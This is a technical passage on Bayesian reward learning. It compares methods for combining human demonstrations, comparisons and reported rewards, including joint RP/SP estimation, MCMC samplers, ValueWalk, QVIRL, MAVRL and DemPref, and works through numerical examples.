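Economists use the same two kinds of evidence, calling people's actual choices revealed preferences and the choices people say they would make stated preferences. Their standard model gives each option a utility made of a systematic part and a random shock, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks have a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula, a link that Rawat and Rust trace in detail. The standard deviation of the shocks is 1.28/β, or about 0.64 when β is 2. Economists cannot separate the size of the preferences from the size of the shocks with one data set, but they can estimate the ratio of the noise levels in two data sets that share the same preferences.

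Ben-Akiva and Morikawa introduced joint estimation on this basis in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied it to a rail operator that wanted to know whether more trains with high-grade cars would attract passengers from buses and private cars. Past choices could not answer this, so the researchers also asked travellers to rank the three modes in hypothetical situations. The method works as follows:

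1. Write the utility of each option as a weighted sum of its features, such as cost and travel time. Use the same weights for real choices and survey answers, but let each source have extra terms of its own.
2. Multiply all the utilities in the survey model by a relative scale parameter, μ. If μ is below 1, the survey answers are noisier than the real choices.
3. Find the weights, extra terms and μ that maximise the sum of the two log-likelihoods.

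Analysts without special software can fit the survey answers first, which gives the weights multiplied by μ. They then use these scaled weights to score each option in the real choices, and fit the real choices with that score as the only variable, whose coefficient is 1/μ.

In the railway study μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the two sources were about equally noisy. Survey answers are usually noisier than real choices. In a Dutch study of rail and car travel, described by Hensher and colleagues, the ratio was 0.27. This means that the standard deviation of the survey noise was about four times as large as that of the noise in real choices, and the variance about 14 times as large. Hensher and colleagues mistakenly give the factor of four for the variance.

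The method makes sense only if both sources reflect the same preferences, and we can test this with the data. Suppose we estimate from the commuter's walks a weight of −2.0 for mud and −0.8 for an extra step. If the survey answers give −1.0 and −0.4, both weights have halved, as we would expect from the same preferences with twice the noise. If they give −1.0 and −0.8, no single μ can explain both weights, and the commuter seems to care relatively more about distance when answering the survey.

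Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, turned this idea into a formal test. The analyst fits each source separately, then fits both with proportional weights, and calculates

2 × (sum of the separate log-likelihoods − joint log-likelihood)

If the preferences are the same, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of shared weights. In the railway study, the separate log-likelihoods are −149.25 and −271.18, and the joint one is −427.59. With four shared weights, the statistic is 14.3, well above the 7.8 needed to reject shared preferences at the 5% level. The real choices imply that business travellers value an hour at about 1,500 yen, compared with 400 yen in the survey answers and 560 yen in the joint model. So similar noise levels don't guarantee similar preferences. However,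 the survey model used only bus and car passengers, so part of the gap may come from differences between the groups of people.

In 1999, Hensher and colleagues cited more than a dozen such tests with few serious rejections, but later results are less encouraging. Whitehead and Lew (2016), in *Estimating Recreation Benefits through Joint Estimation*, cite a reanalysis of moose hunter data that rejected consistency between trips and survey answers. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) is closer to the problem of combining actions with reported values, because it compares people's choices with the valuations they state. Assuming that tastes and noise are normally distributed, it tests 84 groupings of data and frequently rejects stable preferences.

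If the data fail the test, a builder can let the conflicting weights differ between the sources and share the rest. At least one weight must be shared, according to Biswas, Bhat and Pinjari in *The use of pooled RP-SP choice data to simultaneously identify alternative attributes*. Passing the test is only mildly reassuring, because the test may miss a real difference when the data set is small, and comparing the sources cannot reveal an error that affects both equally.

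### What a wrong β costs

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. They used a 10 × 10 grid with tiles of four colours, where the unknown reward gives each colour a value. In a calibration phase, the person receives a known reward function and gives feedback as if it were their own. The estimate for each feedback type is the β that makes this feedback most probable. The simulations used four calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and recovered β with an average error of about 0.05. The learner then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward.

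When simulated people made many mistakes, a learner that fitted β did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β. Fitting β also helped with some people whose mistakes were systematic. In one test, simulated people were short-sighted and paid too much attention to extreme rewards. On a scale where 0 is the best policy for the true reward and 1 is random behaviour, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. These averages are rough because the test used only a few simulated rewards.

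Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β for such a person varied with the reward function, so a value from the calibration phase did not carry over to other reward functions.

A small study with seven people gave similar results. The demonstrations used deliberately slippery controls, and fitting β improved what the learner inferred from them. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study did not include numerical reward reports. It also relied on people being able to adopt a reward that someone else had chosen, which is easier for coloured tiles than for most real tasks. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that one could instead estimate β from ordinary feedback by averaging over the unknown reward, but the scale problem then returns unless something fixes the size of the rewards. (In their grid,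 every candidate reward has the same overall size.)

Overestimating β makes the learner treat mistakes as deliberate. Suppose H1 is true and the expert goes left once by accident. That trip favours H3 over H1 by 6 to 1 if β = 2, but by 8,100 to 1 if β = 10. Underestimating β mostly makes learning slower. With β = 0.2, it takes 20 trips to the right to favour H1 over H3 by 37 to 1, compared with two trips when β = 2. In the simulations, underestimation barely affected regret but made the inferred reward values less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it.

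That advice needs two qualifications. The first concerns the accompanying proof that, if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the walk home is a counterexample. A commuter who loves the bakery and never errs always takes the street. But if the learner assumes a β of 1, every such walk favours the mud explanation over the bakery explanation, so the learner becomes steadily more confident in the wrong one.

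A low β for actions is cautious only if actions are the sole evidence. If there are also reports, a low β gives the reports more influence, as when lowering β to 0.5 moved H3 ahead of H2. A builder who is unsure about both sources should lower β and raise σ together.

### When one misunderstanding shapes both sources

Even when the noise level for each source is correct, multiplying their likelihoods can overstate the evidence if their errors are related. Suppose a commuter takes the street instead of the park and rates the park badly, and each piece of evidence on its own favours "dislikes the park" over "doesn't mind the park" by 4 to 1. Multiplying these ratios gives 16 to 1. But the commuter may wrongly believe that the park is flooded, which would explain both the route and the rating.

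We can calculate how much this matters. A commuter who dislikes the park takes the street with probability 0.8 and gives a bad rating with probability 0.8. A commuter who doesn't mind the park but wrongly believes it is flooded does the same. Averaged over those with and without this belief, commuters who don't mind the park do each with probability 0.2. The table varies the share of commuters with the false belief while keeping the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence at 4 to 1.

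| Share with the false belief | Likelihood of both if the commuter dislikes the park | Likelihood of both if not | Combined evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.08 | 8 to 1 |
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 4 to 1 |

In the last row, the false belief is the only reason someone who doesn't mind the park would avoid it or rate it badly. The rating then gives no information beyond what the walk already gives, so a model that multiplies their likelihoods counts the same evidence twice. With equal priors, it would give "dislikes the park" a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.80.

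Morikawa and colleagues warn that if the errors in a person's real choices and survey answers are related, joint estimation still approaches the right weights as data accumulate, but the usual standard errors are wrong. *Combining RP and SP data* makes a similar criticism of a popular version of the method, because repeated answers from one person are not strictly independent. The result about the weights applies to errors that average out over many people, not to those of a commuter who makes the same error every day because they still believe the park is flooded.

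Analysts can also create the problem when they try to balance the two sources. Whitehead and Lew had four survey answers from each of 204 anglers in Alaska. To keep either source from dominating, they entered each angler's most-visited fishing site four times, as if it were four separate choices. One of their models then estimated an extreme difference in noise between trips and survey answers, and they suspect that the artificially uniform trip data contributed to it.

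The most direct remedy is a shared error term, which appears in both likelihoods:

P(A, F | R) = Σ P(A | R, e) × P(F | R, e) × P(e)

Here e is the misunderstanding, and the sum runs over its possible values. In the park calculation, e is either "believes the park is flooded" or "doesn't". Biswas and colleagues use a continuous version, in which each person has a random liking for each mode of travel that affects both real choices and survey answers. The size of the shared error is hard to know. Data from many people can help estimate it, but with one expert the builder has to assume a value or ask the expert what they believe about the park.

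A shared personal factor can also be useful. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses stated choices to control for hidden differences between people when estimating what causes their actual choices, with retirement decisions as the example.

A cruder remedy is to discount one of the likelihoods by raising it to a power w between 0 and 1:

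P(R | A, F) ∝ P(R) × P(A | R) × P(F | R)^w

With w = 0.5, a rating that favours one hypothesis by 4 to 1 counts as 2 to 1, and the combined evidence is 8 to 1, the same as when 10% of commuters hold the false belief. For a Gaussian report, discounting by w is equivalent to dividing σ by the square root of w. Discounting can be used without knowing what went wrong, but it weakens every report, even those about places the expert understands well.

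The builder can also put a prior on β. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give β a gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers, and sample it together with the reward function. If β on the small map is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the average likelihood of two trips to the right is 0.555 under H1 and 0.086 under H3. The trips therefore favour H1 by 6.5 to 1, compared with 37 to 1 when the observer is certain that β is 2. The builder has to multiply the likelihoods of the two trips before averaging over β, because the same expert made both.

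A prior on β protects against overconfidence in the actions, but it doesn't model an error that the actions and reports share. An observer worried about the flooded park still needs a shared error term or a discount. The prior on β also has to be chosen together with the prior on rewards. If nothing fixes the size of the rewards, the actions determine only the product of β and the reward, and the split between the two depends on their priors.

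## Computing the posterior

Computing the posterior over three hypotheses took only a few multiplications. A realistic reward function may have hundreds of unknown values, or may be a neural network, so nobody can list every possibility. The methods differ mainly in how often they compute optimal behaviour for a candidate reward function, which is usually the slowest step.

### A finite list of candidates

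The simplest approach treats the worked example as a program and gives it a longer list. Melo and Lopes draw a finite sample of reward functions from the prior and proceed roughly as follows:

1. Solve the MDP for each candidate and store the Q-values.
2. Give each candidate a starting weight.
3. For each observed action or reported value, multiply every weight by the likelihood of that evidence.
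4. Divide the weights by their sum.

All the planning happens in the first step. The experiments used 500 candidates, so even a driving task with 16,875 states needed only 500 solutions per run. Each new piece of evidence then required 500 multiplications.

Two details of Melo and Lopes's method need changing. Their formula makes each candidate's starting weight proportional to its prior density, although the candidates are already drawn from the prior. A reward function that is twice as probable as another is twice as likely to be on the list and gets twice the weight, so the prior counts twice. The starting weights should be equal. They also suggest merging candidates that have the same optimal actions everywhere. Under their noise model, this loses no information if actions are the only evidence, but it would merge H1 and H2 on the small map, and the expert's report about M could no longer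 separate them.

The method fails when there are many unknown values, because few candidates fit all the evidence. The effective number of candidates, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this. Suppose the reward of each cell in a grid has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the expert reports that one cell's reward is 0, with σ = 0.4. That report halves the effective number. After nine such reports about different cells, 500 candidates have an effective number of about one.

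The remaining candidate may still be a poor fit, but its posterior probability will be close to one because the program compares it only with the others on the list. Melo and Lopes's experiments could not reveal this problem, since their list always included the true reward.

### Monte Carlo over reward functions

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) generates candidates as it goes. It moves from one reward function to another in such a way that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The first of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's two samplers repeats these steps:

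1. Draw a new reward function and a new β from their priors.
2. Solve the MDP for that reward function and calculate the likelihood of the evidence.
3. Move to the new pair with probability min(1, new likelihood / current likelihood). Otherwise, stay and count the current pair again.

P(A, F) cancels in the ratio, so there is no need to calculate it. The prior also cancels, because the proposals are drawn from it. On the small map, with β fixed at 2, a sampler at H1 would accept a proposed move to H2 14% of the time and a proposed move to H3 3% of the time. Over a long run, the sampler would spend 86% of its steps at H1, which matches the exact calculation.

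Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's printed pseudocode divides the likelihood by the prior, but their derivation gives the plain ratio above. The extra division would cancel the prior. This makes no difference for the rewards in their experiments, because the prior on rewards was uniform, but it would remove their gamma prior on β.

They ran 10,000 steps and discarded the first 2,000, which still depended on the starting point. Every step requires solving the MDP again, because changing the reward of G can change the Q-value of going Right at the start. On a larger map, it could change the Q-values of actions many steps away. The likelihood of a report about M depends only on the proposed reward of M. The table shows what each kind of evidence requires under the likelihoods described earlier.

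| Evidence | What the program needs for each proposed reward function |
|---|---|
| Reported value of a state | That state's reward |
| Score, rating or summed-reward comparison of trajectories | The discounted sum of rewards along each trajectory |
| Praise or blame, treated as an advantage | The value of the learner's current policy |
| Action or stop | The optimal Q-values, so a solved MDP |

The second sampler is for the reward-augmented model, in which the rewards the expert received are hidden variables. It repeatedly draws a sequence of rewards given the current reward function, then proposes a new reward function given those rewards and accepts or rejects the proposal using the expert's actions.

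The same idea is more useful when the person has reported some rewards. The program can first update the prior on the reports, then draw proposals from the updated prior and accept or reject them using only the action likelihood. If M has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a report of 0.1 with σ = 0.4 changes the mean to 0.09 and the standard deviation to 0.37. This avoids planning for reward functions that the reports have made improbable.

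With many unknown values, however, proposals drawn from the prior rarely fit the actions, so the sampler hardly moves. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, instead proposes a neighbouring point on a grid of reward functions. Its proposals are accepted more often, but successive samples are nearly identical. When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tried PolicyWalk, the starting point mattered most, and the sampler improved only slightly on the initial reward function. A chain that starts near one peak of the posterior may never reach the others, so a builder should run several chains from different starting points and check that they agree.

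Planning also becomes much slower on large problems. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that training a neural network to estimate Q-values can take hours, and a sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times.

### Sampling Q-values instead

ValueWalk avoids this planning by working backwards. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose Q-values and calculate the rewards that would produce them, using the Bellman equation:

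R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

This takes one subtraction per action, plus an average over next states if the outcome is uncertain. On the small map, suppose the sampler proposes values of 0.9 for going Right at the start, 0 for going Left, and 1 for continuing from M to G. The reward for reaching M is then 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 and the reward for reaching G is 1, which is H1. If the sampler instead proposes 0 for continuing from M, the reward for reaching M is 0.9 and the result is H2.

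For each proposal, ValueWalk evaluates the prior at the recovered rewards and the action likelihood at the proposed Q-values. It also multiplies by a determinant, because converting Q-values to rewards generally changes volume. The determinant depends only on the transitions, the discount factor and the best action in each state, so the program can store it until a best action changes. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference.

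They use only demonstrations, but it is easy to derive a version that includes reported rewards. If R_Q(s) is the reward of state s recovered from the proposed Q-values, the posterior over Q-values is

P(Q | A, F) ∝ prior(R_Q) × determinant × Π P(a | s, Q) × Π exp(−(u − R_Q(s))² / 2σ²)

The first product runs over the actions and the second over the reports. Both likelihoods now take little compute to evaluate. The two proposals above give the same probability of going Right, but they imply rewards of 0 and 0.9 for M, so the report still favours H1 by 7 to 1. The proof that ValueWalk samples rewards from the right posterior also covers this version, since it does not depend on the form of the likelihood.

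The number of Q-values must match the number of unknown rewards. If a second door also led to G, sampling Q-values freely could give G two different rewards, one for each door. For rewards that depend only on the current state, Bajgar and colleagues recommend sampling one value per state instead.

ValueWalk can also use gradients, because the effect of a small change in the Q-values is easy to calculate. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses these gradients to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted. The table gives the number of seconds needed for one effective sample, which is as informative as one independent draw from the posterior.

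| Sampler | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to draw 1,000 effective samples for the largest grid, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. On the nine-state grid, statistical tests showed no significant difference between their posteriors, so ValueWalk's extra speed did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

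Larger problems need a neural network for the Q-values, and ValueWalk then samples the network's parameters. If the transition probabilities are also unknown, ValueWalk recovers rewards only for recorded steps, using the next state in the record. This would seriously limit the version with reports, because a report about an unvisited place has no recorded next state. Training is also slow, taking between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft.

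### Fitting a simple distribution

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. The builder chooses a simple family of distributions, such as a Gaussian for each reward, and the program adjusts the means and standard deviations to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = average of log P(A, F | R) over q − KL(q, prior)

Here q is the simple distribution, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The first term favours rewards that explain the evidence, and the second keeps q close to the prior. The ELBO equals log P(A, F) minus the KL divergence of q from the true posterior, so maximising it gives the member of the family with the smallest divergence, which is the true posterior itself if the family includes it.

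Chan and van der Schaar applied this idea to large IRL problems in 2021 with a method called AVRIL. One neural network, the encoder, outputs a mean and variance for the reward in each state. In principle, each reward function drawn from the encoder needs its own Q-values, but AVRIL trains a single Q-network for all of them, a shortcut that Chan and van der Schaar call "theoretically suspect". An additional term in the objective penalizes the Q-network when the rewards it implies are improbable under the encoder.

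*X-KD* (2026) points out that AVRIL's likelihood does not depend on the reward, which is inconsistent with the ELBO. The actions train the Q-network, and their information reaches the encoder only through the additional term. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that the reward keeps changing while the Q-network is learning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning keeps it fixed.

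Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), published in August 2026, keeps the uncertainty about Q-values. It works as follows:

1. A network gives each Q-value a mean and a standard deviation, and estimates how strongly different Q-values are correlated.
2. The Bellman equation converts these into a distribution over rewards. This requires the maximum of several Gaussians, which is not Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it by combining two actions at a time.
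3. Another approximation gives the probability of each observed action, averaged over the possible Q-values.
4. Training maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, minus the KL divergence of the reward distribution from the prior.

The correlations matter because evidence often constrains combinations of values. After the two trips on the small map, for example, M might be worth 0.9 or G might be worth 1, but probably not both. Independent Gaussians for M and G cannot represent this.

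Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL, AVRIL and ValueWalk on 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with five short demonstrations. Accurate 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. ValueWalk's did so 89% of the time, QVIRL's 90% and AVRIL's only 52%. AVRIL's intervals are too narrow because the encoder's rewards have to agree with one set of Q-values. This result is strong evidence against using AVRIL's uncertainty to make cautious decisions, especially since the researchers had tuned the weight of AVRIL's additional term on separate grids to match ValueWalk as closely as possible.

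QVIRL's objective is not exactly an ELBO, because it averages each action's probability before taking the logarithm instead of averaging the logarithm. Its good coverage suggests that this did little harm with 25 observed steps. The published method uses only demonstrations, but reports would be easy to add because the reward distribution is already Gaussian. If a state's reward has mean m and standard deviation s, a report u contributes

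−((u − m)² + s²) / 2σ²

to the objective, apart from a constant. The program would not need to draw any samples to calculate this, although nobody knows how well the resulting intervals would perform until someone tests them.

### How MAVRL combines several kinds of feedback

MAVRL extends AVRIL to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Baur and colleagues train an encoder and a Q-network together by repeating these steps:

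1. Take a small batch from each data set.
2. Use the encoder to get a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the reward of every step in the batches. (This σ is the encoder's uncertainty, not the noise in a report.)
3. Draw a reward for each step as μ + σ × ε, where ε is standard normal noise. Writing the draw this way lets the program calculate how changing μ or σ would change the result.
4. Use the Q-network to get the Q-values.
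5. Calculate the likelihood for each kind of feedback. Comparisons and ratings use sums of the drawn rewards, while demonstrations and stops use the Q-values.
6. Add the KL term and a temporal-difference term, then adjust both networks to improve the total.

The temporal-difference term connects the networks. For a recorded step from s to s′, followed by action a′, the Q-network implies the reward

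δ = Q(s, a) − γ × Q(s′, a′)

The term is the log-probability of δ under the encoder's Gaussian for that step. The program can then learn from demonstrations without solving an MDP, and adding a new kind of feedback requires only a likelihood for it. Reported rewards would be easy to add, since their Gaussian likelihood could use the sampled reward directly.

One problem is that a′ is the recorded next action, which may not be optimal. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a step with zero reward leads to a state where one action has a Q-value of 1 and another has a Q-value of 0. The optimal Q-value of the step is 0.9. If the recorded trajectory then takes the worse action, δ is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.9, so the term pushes the encoder towards assigning the step a reward of 0.9 instead of 0. Such steps would have been common in Baur and colleagues' grid experiments, where the trajectories used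 for comparisons and ratings came from a random policy. QVIRL and ValueWalk avoid this error by using the best next action or a close approximation to it.

### Does MAVRL need hand-set weights?

To support their claim that nobody has to weight the sources by hand, Baur and colleagues give the example of one demonstration and 25 comparisons, whose relative weights would be arbitrary in an ordinary combined loss. Bayes' rule does settle those weights once the noise levels are known, because it adds up the log-likelihoods of all the evidence. But MAVRL's printed objective is

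Σ (average log-likelihood in each data set) − λ_KL × KL(q, prior) + λ_TD × (temporal-difference term)

Averaging divides the weight of each comparison by 25 and leaves the single demonstration at full weight. This is equivalent to raising the joint likelihood of n pieces of evidence to the power 1/n, so a large data set has no more influence than a small one.

The coefficient λ_KL cannot correct this unless all the data sets are the same size. The table applies different weights to the two trips and one report on the small map. It leaves out the temporal-difference term and lets q assign any probabilities to the three hypotheses.

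| Objective | H1: G pays 1 | H2: M pays 0.9 | H3: L pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-likelihoods, λ_KL = 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.857 | 0.120 | 0.023 |
| Average for each data set, λ_KL = 1 | 0.766 | 0.107 | 0.127 |
| Average for each data set, λ_KL = 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.019 | 0.026 |

With λ_KL = 1, averaging makes H3 more than five times as probable as it should be, and 200 trips to the right would give the same row as two. Lowering λ_KL to 0.5 restores the full weight of the trips but counts the report twice. The main grid experiments used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. Under the printed objective, the demonstration therefore had 64 times the weight, relative to a single comparison, that it would have under Bayes' rule.

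The other coefficient, λ_TD, also affects the balance between kinds of feedback. Comparisons and ratings train the encoder directly, but demonstrations and stops reach it only through the temporal-difference term. If λ_TD were zero, demonstrations would have no effect on the inferred reward, and Baur and colleagues acknowledge that λ_TD must be positive for these two kinds of feedback. They report that performance is stable over a broad range of values. Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's posterior was highly sensitive to the same coefficient, returning to the prior when it was too low and collapsing towards a single reward function when it was too high. Both findings could be correct, since a policy can perform well even when the posterior's uncertainty about the reward is badly wrong.

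Baur and colleagues chose both coefficients by automatic search, between 0.001 and 2, for each environment and combination of feedback. Their code release lists 66 searches for each of the two main sets of results and stores the chosen settings separately for every case. In the experiments with equal amounts of feedback, the search also switched "importance weighting" on or off. The paper does not explain this option, which may have changed the balance again. They scored each setting by the return of the resulting policy, which they could measure because they knew the true reward, so someone learning an unknown reward could not choose settings this way.

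MAVRL therefore replaces hand-set weights with weights that depend partly on the sizes of the data sets and partly on a search. The averaging is easy to fix by multiplying each average by the number of items in its data set and setting λ_KL to 1. The search for λ_TD, the single set of Q-values and the independent Gaussians would remain. MAVRL's result is best treated as an estimate of the reward with a rough indication of where evidence is scarce. It is closest to a true posterior for comparisons and ratings, whose likelihoods use the drawn rewards directly, and furthest from one for demonstrations and stops.

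QVIRL has a similar problem on large tasks. Its tabular version keeps the balance that Bayes' rule requires, but the version that trains on small batches adds a coefficient to the KL term, and Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge that this loses the natural weighting.

### What the speed costs

Baur and colleagues' MCMC baseline took about 155 seconds per run on three grid environments, and MAVRL took about 5 seconds on the same hardware. MAVRL's policies did about as well as the baseline's or better. Some of the speed difference may come from the software, since the baseline is a separate program in another language. MAVRL also trained on the spacecraft-landing task in 47 seconds, where the baseline was impractical because it has to solve an MDP for every proposal.

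These times exclude the search for settings. With equal amounts of feedback, each search tried 125 to 200 settings and, for the grids, trained 20 models per setting. At 5 seconds per model, one search takes about 3.5 to 5.5 hours of computing, far longer than a single MCMC run. The search makes sense if the same settings will work for many later runs, but for one small problem MCMC is simpler and more accurate.

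For a large problem, a builder can first test the fast method on a small version, using simulated experts with known rewards. Comparing the fast method's intervals with ValueWalk's would show whether it is overconfident. The simulated data should include actions and reports in about the same proportions as the real data, because coverage measured on demonstrations alone would not detect a mistake in how the program weights the two kinds of data.

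## Choosing whether to ask for an action or a reward

In the examples so far, the observer has used whatever evidence arrived. An observer who can ask for more has to choose between requesting another demonstration and asking about rewards. To choose, the observer can use the current posterior to calculate how much it is likely to learn from each query.

### Expected information gain

The usual measure is based on entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which expresses the uncertainty in a set of probabilities in bits. Two equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and the three hypotheses on the small map start at 1.58 bits. The expected information gain of a query is the average amount by which its answer will reduce the entropy of the posterior. Bıyık and colleagues also give an equivalent formula that is easier to calculate by hand:

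information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if R were known

The first term is large when the observer can't predict the answer. The second term is the part of that uncertainty due to the expert's noise, which would remain even if the observer knew the reward function.

Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, the observer can either watch the expert make one choice or ask whether M is rewarded, a question the expert answers wrongly 10% of the time. The expert goes right with probability 0.858 under H1 and H2 and 0.142 under H3, or 0.619 on average. The choice therefore has an entropy of 0.96 bits, of which 0.59 is noise, so watching it provides an expected 0.37 bits of information. The answer to the question is "yes" with an average probability of 0.367, so its entropy is 0.95 bits. Noise accounts for 0.47 of that, so asking provides an expected 0.48 bits.

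The table shows how these values change as evidence comes in.

| Evidence so far | Another demonstration | Question about M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Right | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Right, Right | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Right, Left | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Right, "no" | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Right, "no", Right | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Demonstrations eventually stop providing information because H1 and H2 predict the same actions. After two trips to the right, 1.09 bits of uncertainty remain, of which 0.99 concern the choice between H1 and H2. Any number of further trips could remove only the other 0.10 bits, which concern H3. The same two trips make the question about M slightly more valuable, because H2 becomes almost exactly as probable as the alternatives combined. If the expert instead goes right once and left once, the two choices cancel out and both queries return to their original values.

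The last two rows assume that each time a question is repeated, the answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If the expert misunderstood the question the first time, asking it again may provide no new information.

Queries also differ in the time and effort they require. A demonstration may take a minute, and a question may be tedious or hard to understand. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the information gain of each query and choose the query with the largest difference. Suppose a demonstration costs 0.1 bits and a question 0.3. The observer then starts with a demonstration, for a net gain of 0.27 bits against 0.18 for the question. If the expert goes right, the question becomes the better choice, with a net gain of 0.23 bits against 0.03. If the answer is "no", another demonstration is worth its cost, but repeating the question isn't. If the expert goes right again,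 neither query is worth its cost, so the observer stops. With equal costs, the observer would have started with the question. In practice, it is hard to decide how many seconds of the expert's time one bit is worth.

### Asking where the candidates disagree

Melo and Lopes use a cheaper rule that doesn't require imagining every possible answer. In each state, every candidate reward function votes on the actions, with its posterior probability as its weight. An action gets +1 from a candidate that makes it optimal and −1 from one that doesn't. The score of a state x is the highest total:

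W(x) = max over a of Σ p(h) × h(x, a)

Here p(h) is the probability of candidate h, and h(x, a) is its vote. The score is 0.8 when the leading action has 90% of the probability and 0.1 when it has only 55%. The algorithm asks for a demonstration in the state with the lowest score, where the vote is closest.

In tests on random MDPs with 10 states, this rule did slightly better than a method based on expected information gain and took far less computing time. It also scaled well to a large driving task, where Melo and Lopes needed only about 10 queries to identify the right one of 500 candidates. A smaller maze took about 20 queries, perhaps because its reward was sparse, so many candidates led to the same actions in much of the maze.

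They also prove a bound on the number of queries. With N candidates, the probability of choosing the wrong one is below δ after

t ≥ (1/λ) × log(N/δ)

queries, where λ depends on the noise and on how well the available states separate the candidates. The logarithm is the attractive part. Suppose there are two actions, the expert errs 10% of the time and the learner assumes 20%. Then λ is at most 0.094, and 500 candidates require at least 99 queries for 95% confidence. Doubling the list adds only about seven more.

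The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true reward function is on the list.
- Every candidate has exactly one optimal action in each state. With ties, the bound often becomes infinite.
- The learner overestimates the expert's noise. If it assumes exactly the right level, λ is zero and the bound is again infinite.
- Any two states are linked by a chain in which only one candidate changes its recommended action at each step. This fails if the list is rich enough to include every possible policy, and the learner then has to sample every state anyway.

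The simulations gave the learner the exact noise level and used tasks with ties, so the theorem doesn't cover them and they don't test the bound. They are still good evidence that the rule works.

The rule can also choose a reward question. The learner finds the state with the closest vote, groups the candidates by the action they recommend there, and asks for the reward of whichever state best separates the groups. On the small map, the groups are {H1, H2} and {H3}, so the learner would ask about L. After two trips to the right, a yes/no question about L provides only 0.03 bits of information, compared with 0.53 for M. Asking about L makes sense for a robot that will stay on this map, where only the choice between Left and Right matters, but not for one that will move to another map.

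Choosing reward questions carefully helped only a little when Melo and Lopes tested it with a sparse reward on their 19 × 10 grid. If all 190 cells are equally likely to be the goal, asking about any one of them gives 0.05 bits of information, so no cell is a better choice than another. A question such as "is the goal in the top half?" would give a full bit. With a shaped reward, random questions already worked so well that they left little room for improvement. Choosing reward questions carefully should therefore help most between these extremes, when some states are informative and others aren't.

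### DemPref: one demonstration, then comparisons

The best-developed method for combining demonstrations with chosen questions is DemPref. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced it for robots that people find hard to control. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from an obstacle, so the unknowns are the weights. DemPref has two stages:

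1. The person gives one or more demonstrations. A Boltzmann model over whole trajectories turns these into a first belief about the weights.
2. The robot generates two trajectories, asks which is better, updates the belief with the Bradley-Terry model, and repeats.

A comparison is more accurate than a demonstration but gives at most 1 bit of information. A demonstration is imprecise but informative enough to narrow the search to roughly the right region, where comparisons work well.

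In simulation, one demonstration plus 10 comparisons gave as good an estimate of the weights as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a task where a robot arm reaches for a goal. Three demonstrations were better than one in the driving and landing tasks but worse in the robot-arm task. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the demonstrations in that task. Another possible cause is that their formula leaves out the Boltzmann denominator. Without it, each demonstration pulls the weights towards the features of the demonstrated trajectory, even if the expert is perfect, and three demonstrations pull harder than one.

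The robot learned more from each question when people ranked all the options instead of picking only their favourite. Ranking three trajectories taught it as much as picking the best of five. It also helped to include the demonstration as an option and replace it whenever the person preferred another. This helped most when the demonstration was bad. In the driving task with a bad demonstration, 10 of these questions did as well as far more than 25 ordinary ones.

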